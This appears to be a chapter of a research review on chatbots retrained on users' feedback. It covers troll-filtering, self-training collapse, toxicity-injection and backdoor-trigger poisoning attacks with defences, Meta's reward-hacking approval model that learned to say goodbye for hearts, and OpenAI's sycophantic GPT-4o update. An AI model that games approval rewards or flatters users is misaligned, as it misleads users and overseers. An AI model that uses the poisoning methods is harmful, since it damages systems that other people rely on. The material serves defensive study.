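Judging users works because ten messages from a user are better evidence than one. Suppose a helper's labels disagree with the checking model 20% of the time, a troll's disagree 70% of the time, and the filter removes anyone who disagrees on more than half of their messages. If each account has sent one message, the filter removes 20% of helpers and 70% of trolls. If each has sent ten, and the disagreements are independent, it removes 0.6% of helpers and 85% of trolls.

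A troll who opens a new account for every message therefore faces only the weaker filter. The developer could ignore accounts without a record, but in a demo where most people visit once or twice, that would also discard much of the honest feedback. Ju and colleagues gave every imaginary user about ten messages and did not test new accounts.

They also didn't test a troll who builds up a good record first, a tactic that could defeat the checks proposed for Safebot too. In the example above, with α = 0.5, a user whose earlier labels average 0.9 can submit a plainly false label whose probability is only 0.2. It scores 0.55 and passes. A larger α would catch it, but the user's record would count for less everywhere else.

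Collusion is worse, because the checking model learns from the same users it checks. If thirty accounts agree to mark a false claim about someone as good, and only ten other people rate it, the model learns the colluders' answer. The ten honest users then look like the trolls, and the filter may remove them. The simulated trolls didn't coordinate, but the gaslight trolls accidentally acted as if they had, because they all mislabeled the same kind of message. Every method failed against them.

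### When a model learns from its user every night

Ju and colleagues left open whether a system's errors would build up or correct themselves if it learned from feedback repeatedly. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tests this with language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a phone. None of the simulated users is hostile, but some are polite about failures, and this does nearly as much harm as trolling.

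The model works on 30 tasks a day. A judge decides which attempts succeeded, and the model trains on those every night. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated "lives", most lasting 14 days and a few lasting a year. Most took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy what a customer asks for. An exam on 50 unseen shopping tasks gives a score from 0 to 100.

The models started at about 13. When the judge knew the true outcome of each purchase, they averaged 63 after two weeks. When the model judged its own work, it reached 55 in a week and then fell to 27. Letting it also read the user's comments did not help. Models that did so averaged 23 after two weeks, and in a separate year-long run they ended at 5. Errors did build up, but part of the gap may have another cause, because the models that judged themselves also got second attempts at failed tasks and trained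 on those attempts, while the models with the true outcome did not.

Kongsilp then used a separate small model as the judge, giving it only the request and the user's reaction. The second version of this judge scored politeness as approval. In one case a shopper wanted loafers, the shopping model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this its top score, and the shopping model was trained on the failure that night. In three of the five lives with this judge, the shopping model learned to stop buying things, and its results fell to between 0 and 3 by the next day and never recovered.

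The third version first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. This comparison somewhat favors the third version, because its build instructions included a near copy of the thank-you that had fooled the second. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The fifth learned from one polite give-up on the first night and fell to 0. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although nearly everything they had learned from was a real success. The check was so strict that they got only about two lessons a day, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline.

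Bad lessons were most dangerous early on, when there were few other lessons to balance them. Of the 20 lives that used any version of the reader, seven trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those finished with a score of 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one finished below 28, and that one had never learned anything. Across 97 of the two-week lives, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. This correlation is partly circular, as Kongsilp points out, because a collapsed model produces only failures. The first-night comparison avoids that problem because all the lives began at about the same level.

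The last experiment simulated customer service, where customers can't see whether the agent has changed their booking. They often thanked it sincerely for work it hadn't done, and 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted as successes were failures. The share of exam tasks that the larger model passed fell from 23% to 4% in a month. It fell to 13% even when the model was trained on true successes, possibly because most of those came from one kind of task.

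Trust scores would not have helped here, because the customers had no record of lying and meant what they said. A hostile user could exploit the same weakness by thanking the assistant whenever it fails. This user writes nothing offensive and looks just like a polite customer who hasn't checked the booking.

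## The Virginia Tech experiments: retraining on poisoned conversations

Weeks and colleagues, at Virginia Tech, simulated users who damage a chatbot on purpose, unlike Kongsilp's simulated customers, who did so by accident. They had programs pose as users and abuse a chatbot, retrained it on those conversations along with ordinary ones, and counted how often it then abused people who hadn't provoked it. Si and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, had already measured the abuse that chatbots pick up from their original training data. Weeks and colleagues wanted to know how much more an attacker can add after release, which they call toxicity injection.

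### The self-feeding chatbot

Weeks and colleagues attacked dialog-based learning, in which a chatbot is periodically retrained on recent conversations. They based their set-up on a program that *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) calls a self-feeding chatbot.

That chatbot first learned from conversations between pairs of paid crowdworkers. After release, it estimated from each new message how satisfied the user was, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, it saved the message as a good reply to the conversation so far. For example, if the bot said "I have two dogs" and a satisfied user answered "What breed are they?", the bot saved that question as something to say to someone who mentions their dogs. If the estimate was below 0.5, the bot apologised, asked what it should have said instead, and saved the answer as feedback.

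The bot learned to imitate only the human side of the conversation, because its own replies were full of mistakes. Hancock and colleagues tested the bot by having it pick the right reply from 20 candidates. A version trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation was right 30.3% of the time. When they added 33,000 of the bot's own replies as examples, accuracy fell to 19.3%. When they instead added 60,000 replies by users and 60,000 pieces of feedback, it rose to 39.7%. The gain was smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%, for a bot already trained on all 131,000 human examples.

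Hancock and colleagues did not filter what the crowdworkers typed. Some gave poor replies or misunderstood the instructions, but the researchers expected similar noise in any real service and wanted a method that needed no work from developers. They weren't thinking about sabotage. Their bot chose every reply from a fixed list of 127,712 sentences that earlier crowdworkers had written, so a hostile user could influence which sentence it picked but couldn't add an insult to the list. The Virginia Tech chatbots composed their own replies, so they could learn to say new things.

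### Attacking from one side of the conversation

The attacker in these experiments can only open accounts and type. They have no access to the training process, the bot's replies or other people's messages. But the developer trains on what users type, so the attacker writes directly into the part of the data that the chatbot will imitate.

Weeks and colleagues attacked two small models. They made the first, DD-BART, by training a general language model with 140 million parameters on about 13,000 everyday dialogues from websites for learners of English. The second, a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, had been trained on conversations selected to show empathy, personality and knowledge. It was a much smaller predecessor of the model Meta put online in 2022.

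Other chatbots played the users, because using real people would have been expensive and ethically awkward. A larger BlenderBot talked to DD-BART, and a second copy of the small BlenderBot talked to the first. Each pair produced 24,000 ten-turn conversations. The simulated user wrote five of the turns in each, which gave 120,000 possible training examples. Each example consisted of a user's message and up to three turns before it. The researchers retrained each chatbot five times, each time on a different random half of the examples, and averaged the results.

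The researchers compared two sources of abuse for the poisoned threads: messages drawn at random from a collection of tweets, and messages that another language model wrote to suit the conversation. The injection rate is the percentage of threads that contain at least one abusive message. In the general attack, which aims to make the chatbot abusive to everyone, the attacker was abusive at every available turn of a poisoned thread. If that means all five of the user's turns, a 1% rate takes 240 conversations and 1,200 abusive messages, and a 30% rate takes 7,200 conversations and 36,000 messages. A program can write that many in a few days, though it would need accounts to send them from.

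A rate of 10% is plausible. Based on crowdworkers' ratings, an estimated 9.5% of what people typed in Meta's BlenderBot 3 trial was inappropriate, even without an organised attack. The standard for "inappropriate" was probably looser than Virginia Tech's, but the comparison suggests that a popular public chatbot could collect a lot of abuse even if nobody were trying to poison it.

### How abusive the chatbots became

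After retraining, the researchers gave each chatbot 1,000 clean messages and 1,000 toxic ones. The clean messages came from friendly conversations between crowdworkers, and the toxic ones came from Reddit threads in which an abusive comment had drawn an abusive reply. An automatic classifier then judged the chatbot's answers. The response toxicity rate is the percentage it judged abusive. These are the rates for the strongest general attack on clean messages, which used abuse written by a chatbot trained for the purpose:

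| Injection rate | DD-BART, clean messages | DD-BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, clean messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.64% | 0.04% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 9.58% | 0.20% | 4.64% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 37.80% | 2.66% | 24.38% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 60.52% | 7.60% | 40.06% |
| 40% | 35.40% | 66.54% | 8.70% | 42.88% |

The true rates were probably higher, because Weeks and colleagues had tuned the classifier to avoid false alarms, and it missed about a third of toxic comments in its own test data. If it missed the same share here, DD-BART's true rate would be about 32% rather than the measured 21.98%.

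At low injection rates, the chatbots rarely insulted polite users. With 1% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART insulted about one polite user in 800. The risk was much higher for angry users. At the same injection rate, the most effective attack on DD-BART used random abusive tweets and made it answer 13.78% of toxic messages with abuse. No version of the attack got BlenderBot above 5%.

At higher poisoning rates, abuse that suited the conversation did far more damage to clean exchanges than random tweets. With 30% of threads poisoned, DD-BART replied abusively to 21.98% of clean messages after training on the fitted abuse, but to only 1.52% after training on the tweets. Weeks and colleagues think the fitted abuse was easier to learn because it related to the preceding message. Random tweets have no such connection, so the model has less to generalise from.

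### Why toxic messages drew more abuse

Weeks and colleagues attribute the low rates on clean messages to the chatbots' earlier training, which had given both a strong tendency to be polite. The layout of the poisoned threads probably mattered too.

If the attacker is abusive at all five turns, only the first abusive message follows a clean conversation. Each of the other four has the attacker's previous message in its context, so the chatbot mostly learns to answer abuse with abuse. Ordinary threads offer five clean replies to clean contexts and practically none to toxic ones. With an injection rate *p*, the share of abusive replies among the examples with a clean context is therefore

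$$\frac{p}{p + 5(1-p)}$$

which is 0.2% when *p* is 1%, 2.2% when it is 10% and 7.9% when it is 30%. BlenderBot's measured rates were 0.20%, 2.66% and 7.60%. This is about what one would expect from a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data, as the training objective rewards it for doing. The agreement is partly luck, since the classifier missed some of the abuse and the formula gives 11.8% at an injection rate of 40%, well above the measured 8.70%.

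At 30%, DD-BART was abusive to clean messages nearly three times as often as the formula predicts, so it seems to have learned to be rude in general, even in contexts where the attacker had hardly ever been rude. When messages were toxic, both models were abusive much less often than the replies in their data. Nearly every example with an abusive context had an abusive reply, yet even at 40% DD-BART returned abuse only two thirds of the time. The models' earlier training may well have weakened the effect of the poisoning, or the Reddit comments may have been too unlike the poisoned threads.

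Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot resisted the attack better because it was trained on empathetic conversations. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate this cause from other differences between the chatbots. BlenderBot was also nearly three times the size of DD-BART, had different training settings, and learned from simulated users that were copies of itself. Training DD-BART's underlying model on BlenderBot's conversations and repeating the attack would test the explanation more directly.

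### Backdoors

A general attack is easy to notice because the chatbot starts insulting people at random. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen word or phrase, called the trigger. The operator can test a chatbot with a backdoor on thousands of ordinary messages and find nothing wrong.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to make the trigger and the abuse occur together in the training examples. The attacker puts the trigger in an otherwise polite message, waits for the chatbot's answer, and then sends an abusive message. The developer's procedure turns this exchange into an example with the trigger in the context and the abusive message as the reply to imitate. In each poisoned thread, two of the user's five messages were abusive.

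With 10% of threads poisoned, DD-BART gave a toxic reply to 74.82% of clean messages that contained the trigger and 1.30% of those that didn't. The general attack at the same rate had produced toxic replies to only 3.42% of clean messages, although it used more than twice as much abuse. The trigger attack probably worked better because Weeks and colleagues chose triggers that were rare in ordinary conversation, so there were hardly any polite examples to offset the attacker's. Pupils' names were so vulnerable on SimSimi for the same reason.

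Poisoning a generative model still takes many more examples than poisoning SimSimi did. At an injection rate of 1%, about 240 of the 60,000 training examples paired the trigger with abuse, and DD-BART gave abusive replies to only 0.10% of trigger messages. At 5%, that figure rose to 48.80%. A single hostile entry about a rare name would almost certainly have had no effect on these small models.

BlenderBot resisted the attack when the planted abuse was varied. It gave toxic replies to 6.48% of trigger messages when 10% of threads were poisoned, and to 2.18% when 30% were. The attack succeeded only when the abuse was repetitive, with many messages sharing the same phrases. BlenderBot then gave toxic replies to 70.58% of trigger messages at 10% poisoning and 99.50% at 30%, while remaining polite on more than 99% of messages without the trigger. Repetition makes the attack easier to detect,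 because an operator can search the training data for unusually common phrases.

Earlier researchers planted backdoors in programs that sort texts into categories, and the backdoors worked more than 99% of the time with 10% of the data poisoned. Weeks and colleagues conclude that chatbots are harder to attack this way. A sorting program only has to learn to output one label when the trigger appears, whereas a chatbot has to compose an abusive sentence.

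An innocent user would seldom type a rare trigger, but in a group chat the attacker could type it and everyone else would see the chatbot's reply. Weeks and colleagues also warn that an attacker could choose a political belief or the name of a minority as the trigger, so that the chatbot bullies people who mention it. They did not test this. The attacker would presumably need a higher injection rate for such words, because they occur in many ordinary conversations, from which the chatbot would also learn polite replies.

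### Filters and control labels

The obvious defence is to remove abusive examples before training. Weeks and colleagues tried this with their own toxicity classifier and with Perspective, a widely used moderation service from Google that scores comments from 0 to 1. At the recommended threshold of 0.9, Perspective caught only 17.3% of the abuse, so they lowered the threshold to 0.5.

A developer can add another filter at reply time. The chatbot generates 20 possible replies and discards any that the classifier labels toxic. If the classifier labels all 20 toxic, the chatbot gives the one with the lowest toxicity score.

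With control labels, the abusive examples stay in the training data. The classifier labels every example as toxic or clean, and the label becomes part of the context, so the model learns what each kind of reply looks like. When the chatbot talks to users, the developer always supplies the "clean" label, which is meant to make the model produce the kind of reply that followed this label in training.

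With 30% of threads poisoned, the defences had these effects on replies to toxic messages:

| Defence | DD-BART | BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.52% | 40.06% |
| Filter before training, own classifier | 5.86% | 2.22% |
| Filter before training, Perspective | 10.86% | 10.80% |
| Filters before training and at reply time | 5.42% | 1.02% |
| Control labels | 6.62% | 2.06% |

Filtering at both stages worked best, though for DD-BART the second filter added little to the first. With every defence, both chatbots gave abusive replies to fewer than 1.5% of clean messages. Backdoors were even easier to remove. Filtering before training cut DD-BART's rate of abusive replies to trigger messages from 89.62% to 0.02%, because the filter only has to remove enough examples to break the link between the trigger and the abuse. But when the attacker had adapted to the filter, DD-BART still gave abusive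 replies to 18.24% of toxic messages, even with filtering at both stages.

Even the results against the simpler attacker probably overstate how well the defence works. Weeks and colleagues used the same classifier to select the most toxic text for the attack, to filter the training data, and to judge the chatbot's replies. Because the classifier had helped to select the attack text, it caught about 96% of it, compared with 66% of the toxic comments in its own test data. It would also tend to miss the same kinds of abuse in the replies as in the training data, so some of the abuse that the defence failed to prevent would go uncounted. Perspective, which had no part in choosing the attack text or judging the results, did noticeably worse as a filter.

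In practice an operator doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. When the researchers trained a filter on insults alone, it caught 70% of the attack on DD-BART and 60% of the attack on BlenderBot.

### Simulated users and missing accounts

The simulated users were unnaturally predictable. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, expressed as the number of equally likely tokens it is in effect choosing between. BlenderBot's perplexity was 38.65 on human conversations before retraining, and 1.79 on unseen conversations with the simulated users afterwards. People don't talk that predictably, though Weeks and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that the chatbot had become confident. Abuse may stand out more in such uniform conversations than among real messages, which could make the abuse easier or harder for the model to learn. The researchers say they don't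 know how the simulated conversations affected the attacks.

They also left out the step in which Hancock's chatbot estimated the user's satisfaction. That step was meant to keep confused replies such as "What are you talking about?" out of the training data, and it might have treated some insults as signs of an unhappy user. The chatbot would then have asked the attacker what it should have said, so an attacker could have taught it replies directly instead of relying on it to learn from the conversation.

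The most important omission in the experiments is that they ignore which account each conversation came from. Weeks and colleagues say that modelling users would have complicated the study considerably. A real operator, however, can limit how much each account contributes. If a service collects 24,000 conversations and accepts at most three from each account, an attacker who wants a 10% injection rate needs 800 accounts. The trust scores that Meta's researchers tested might also help, since an account that is abusive in every message is easy to detect. The experiments therefore show how a given injection rate affects a chatbot, but not how hard it would be to reach that rate when the operator checks accounts.

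Weeks and colleagues retrained each chatbot once. In a real service, the next round of training would include new conversations, and it is unclear whether polite users would gradually reduce the abuse or a ruder chatbot would make its users ruder. The researchers describe Microsoft's Tay as a real case of this attack, though the public evidence doesn't establish that.

### Optimus: replacing bad replies

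Several of the same researchers later tried a different defence on a newer model. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) used LLaMA-2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The model was nearly three years old when the paper appeared, but far larger than DD-BART.

Most of their experiments use a ready-made training set instead of simulated chats. For openly offensive material, they used 12,000 toxic examples in a set of 40,000, with the rest ordinary. For abuse that is hard to recognise without context, such as agreeing with a bigoted remark or ignoring someone's hint at self-harm, they used 2,200 toxic examples in a set of 22,000.

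Optimus works in three steps:

1. A language model with safety training reads each example and answers whether it would be safe to continue the conversation. If it says no, Optimus flags the example as toxic.
2. Optimus replaces the flagged reply with a harmless one, either a fixed sentence or a kind reply that another model writes for that context. The chatbot then trains on the altered data.
3. The chatbot gets a second round of training on pairs that consist of a replacement and the toxic reply it replaced.

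The second round uses a method called direct preference optimisation. For a context *x*, a harmless replacement *h* and a toxic original *t*, training tries to increase

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(h \mid x)}{\pi_0(h \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(t \mid x)}{\pi_0(t \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the chatbot gives a reply, π₀ is that probability before this round, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers set β, which limits how far the model may drift, to 0.3. At the start both fractions equal 1, so the score is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If training doubles the probability of the replacement and halves that of the toxic reply, the score rises to about −0.51. This method also makes the toxic reply less likely, whereas ordinary training only makes the replacement more likely.

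These are the response toxicity rates on toxic messages, with replacements written to suit the context:

| Training of LLaMA-2-Chat | Openly offensive | Dependent on context |
|---|---|---|
| No toxic examples | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Toxic examples, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged examples removed | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Flagged replies replaced | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Replaced, then preference training | 1.2% | 3.2% |

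Removing flagged examples worked much less well here than at Virginia Tech in 2023, which supports the suspicion that the earlier filter had an unfair advantage. The new classifier caught about 86% of the openly offensive examples, but it left about 1,700 in a training set of about 29,000, enough to triple the chatbot's rate of offensive replies.

Replacing the replies works better than filtering because the few toxic contexts that filtering leaves in the data nearly all have toxic replies, so the model still learns to answer abuse with abuse. After replacement, the same 1,700 toxic replies remain, but the data also contains more than 10,000 polite replies to similar messages. A fixed sentence had made BlenderBot 3 dodge harmless questions, but Cheruvu and colleagues report no such problem, and scores comparing the chatbot's replies to ordinary messages with human replies barely changed.

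On clean messages, LLaMA-2-Chat was almost never abusive, even without a defence. But the toxic replies in this data came from collections in which the preceding message was often toxic too, so the data contained few examples of abusive replies to polite messages. The result therefore doesn't show that newer models are immune to the general attack.

Cheruvu and colleagues say that Optimus tolerates a classifier that misses up to 85% of one type of abuse. This held for biased opinions and ignored risks, where the chatbot's rate stayed close to the 13.1% it had without toxic examples. But the rate was 46% when the classifier missed 85% of the replies that agreed with toxic remarks, the most common type. The defence also takes more computing. For the smaller dataset, flagging, writing replacements and both rounds of training took about four hours on two graphics processors, compared with 1.2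 hours for ordinary training.

The researchers also repeated the version of the 2023 attacks adapted to evade filters on DD-BART. With filtering at both stages, the chatbot still gave abusive replies to 18.08% of toxic messages, and Optimus reduced this to 0.64%. For backdoors, Optimus cut the rate on trigger messages from 15.56% to 0.04%. The researchers did not repeat this test with BlenderBot or LLaMA-2-Chat, and they judged each example without considering which account had sent it. Optimus can replace only what its first step flags, so a politely worded lie would probably get through.

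## Meta AI and GPT-4o: training on users' ratings

A filter for abuse also misses flattery, which a chatbot can learn from users who mean no harm. Commercial assistants now learn partly from preference feedback, the thumbs and hearts people attach to answers. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI each described giving this feedback more weight in training. Both companies ended up with models that pleased people in ways the developers hadn't wanted, and neither reported an attack.

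### Predicting a heart

Meta AI is the assistant inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users can press and hold one of its messages to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a Love reaction.

They preferred hearts to thumbs because people who gave hearts tended to come back. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that a new user hearted on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is only a correlation, since someone who already likes the assistant will probably both give hearts and return.

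About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, so at that rate they needed roughly 100 million messages to find that many hearts. Each example holds up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The label 0 covers both users who hated the reply and the far larger number who were content and did nothing. The researchers then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability of a heart, which they call P[Love]. If the model's estimate is *p*, it scores log *p* when the user gave a heart and log(1 − *p*) when the user didn't.

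P[Love] ranks a reply that received a heart above one that didn't about 85% of the time. It is poor at telling true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Users often gave a heart to say goodbye.

P[Love] also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom send a heart to an assistant that has just turned them down. The researchers tried to remove the training examples that taught the model this pattern, using a simple safety classifier, but it barely helped. They decided against heavy filtering and kept adversarial examples in the data, relying on a separate safety model to offset them. Ju and colleagues had looked for untrustworthy raters among BlenderBot 3's users, but Meta's newer study describes no such check.

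### Balancing approval against helpfulness and safety

Han and colleagues used P[Love] to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model alongside two other reward models. Paid annotators had supplied the judgements behind both of those. One scores how helpful a reply is, and the other penalises unsafe replies. In outline, training tries to raise

$$0.7\,H + 0.3\,S + w\,L$$

where *H*, *S* and *L* are the average scores for helpfulness, safety and P[Love]. The researchers made three versions that differed only in *w*: a baseline with 0, a moderate version with 0.1 and an aggressive one with 0.3. Because the other weights stayed the same, approval made up about 9% of the total weight in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one.

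For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original model. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so only P[Love] scored replies to prompts in the Love set. A cheerful but unhelpful reply could get the highest score on those prompts, and only training on other prompts counteracted this.

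Meta then assigned real users at random to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The table gives the live results for hearts and "bye", and the results on fixed test prompts for the rest:

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
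| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Since hearts are rare, a 28% rise means 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The moderate version gained about 97 hearts per million, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 187. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can send dozens of hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The moderate version's gain may therefore not be statistically significant, while the aggressive version's gain is much more likely to be.

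The replies became more cheerful and gained exclamation marks, but not length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The aggressive version also began ending chats that weren't over. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat. Both approval-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding approval only when the helpfulness score is already high, which would at least stop the model from saying goodbye at the start of a chat.

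The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages don't mean much, because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary, but the way the helpfulness model was trained does make differences between scores meaningful. A difference of 0.25 implies that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, which is noticeable but not large. The introduction's claim that training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety is more favorable than the results in this table.

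Across ten earlier models, the average P[Love] score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests, and the researchers proposed using it to decide which models to release. But nobody had trained those ten models to raise the score. For the two models trained on it, the average score rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The comparison is rough because the prompts weren't the same, but some overestimate is to be expected when a model is trained to raise the score used to judge it.

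### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious version of this problem with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. It released an update over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy more broadly, as a model pursuing human approval instead of improving its answers.

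By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT is given before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Willison (2025) found this "relatively thin" and much preferred the longer explanation OpenAI published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

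According to the longer account, OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thought users' ratings had probably made the shift worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

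An invented example shows how two harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval would give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the developer adds approval with a weight of 0.35, the honest reply still wins:

$$0.8 + 0.35 \times 0.4 = 0.940 \qquad 0.6 + 0.35 \times 0.9 = 0.915$$

If memory lets the model flatter people more personally, and this raises the flattering reply's approval score from 0.9 to 1.0, the reply's total becomes 0.950 and it wins. On this prompt, the flattering reply wins only when the approval signal is combined with the more personal flattery.

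Some later accounts blame the ratings more firmly than OpenAI did. For example, *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the thumbs signal weakened the other signals, whereas OpenAI said the changes as a group did. OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted the signals or test removing one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. Meta's experiment is better evidence of cause, because its versions differed only in the weight on approval. But Han and colleagues measured cheerfulness and goodbyes, and didn't test whether their model became more willing to agree with false or dangerous statements.

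### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's automatic tests of the update's skills and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

The live trial was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers have improved. Meta's proposal to screen new models with P[Love] has the same weakness, though Han and colleagues say developers should use P[Love] only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

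The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers. Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone. The company trusted the favourable numbers over their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when live trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. In its first post, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a click. Meta's researchers had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with people coming back, but their model still learned to say goodbye.

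OpenAI kept the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right, and it raises the question of how much developers can learn from users' reactions by handling them well.

### Is users' feedback worth learning from?

People also give feedback in words, such as "great job" or "that's wrong, the total should include tax". In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two public collections of conversations for such remarks. WildChat contains ordinary conversations with GPT models from people who agreed to share them. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models and often try to break them. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

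The messages that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. In LMSYS they were also the worst-written requests, and many came from people trying to jailbreak the model (get it to break its safety rules). Liu and colleagues reproduce a real case in which a user praises a model for a jailbroken answer. The user may simply want the model to continue, with no thought of influencing its training, but a developer who rewards every praised answer would reward that one too.

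The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Vicuna, on the feedback. Making praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely generally improved Mistral, but Vicuna got worse on WildBench, a set of long and difficult requests. In another experiment, a stronger model rewrote 20,000 criticised replies, either after reading the user's complaint or from the original request alone. Training on the rewrites informed by complaints gave better scores than training on the others in three of four comparisons on short questions. On WildBench it gave worse scores in all four, at worst 31.8 compared with 51.7.

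Some of this noise may have come from the researchers' tools. They used a language model to find the feedback, but it found only 36% of it in conversations they had labelled by hand. About four in ten of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Another language model, GPT-4, graded the final tests.

That marking is the target of Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and planted mistakes in them, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every user instead of only the inactive ones. Then they asked models to improve the damaged answers, with or without a simulated complaint that explained how to fix the mistake. They did the same with 1,000 real complaints from shared conversations. These are the shares of answers in which the model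 dealt with the problem:

| Model and data | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted mistakes | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

But when an automated judge compared the larger model's two answers, it more often preferred the one written without the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at cases where the answer written with the complaint fixed the problem and the other didn't. For real complaints, the judge picked the larger model's fixed answer 34% of the time. It could also declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily prefer the unfixed answer in the remaining cases, but it missed many repairs.

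Their explanation is that a model that can't find a mistake when rewriting an answer often also misses it when judging answers, and so chooses based on style. If so, automated judges will undervalue feedback when users have information that the models lack, which may partly explain Liu's disappointing results.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it looks in the table. An answer in these conversations counted as a success if it did what the complaint asked, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Human annotators also agreed poorly with the automatic scoring of these cases, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for planted mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they only had models revise answers and didn't train any.

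The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya's group discarded all praise, and a filter then removed about half of the remaining complaints because they wouldn't apply to other users. Their study therefore supports learning from specific complaints, but it provides no evidence for learning from thumbs up or hearts, the reactions most likely to reward flattery. They also tried a complaint that the answer was wrong, with no explanation, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys. It raised the larger model's success on planted mistakes by 3.4 percentage points, about a third of the gain from a full explanation.

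All the complaints about planted mistakes were true. Neither study tested whether a model would accept a false correction from a hostile user who complained about a correct answer.

### What the providers' policies allow

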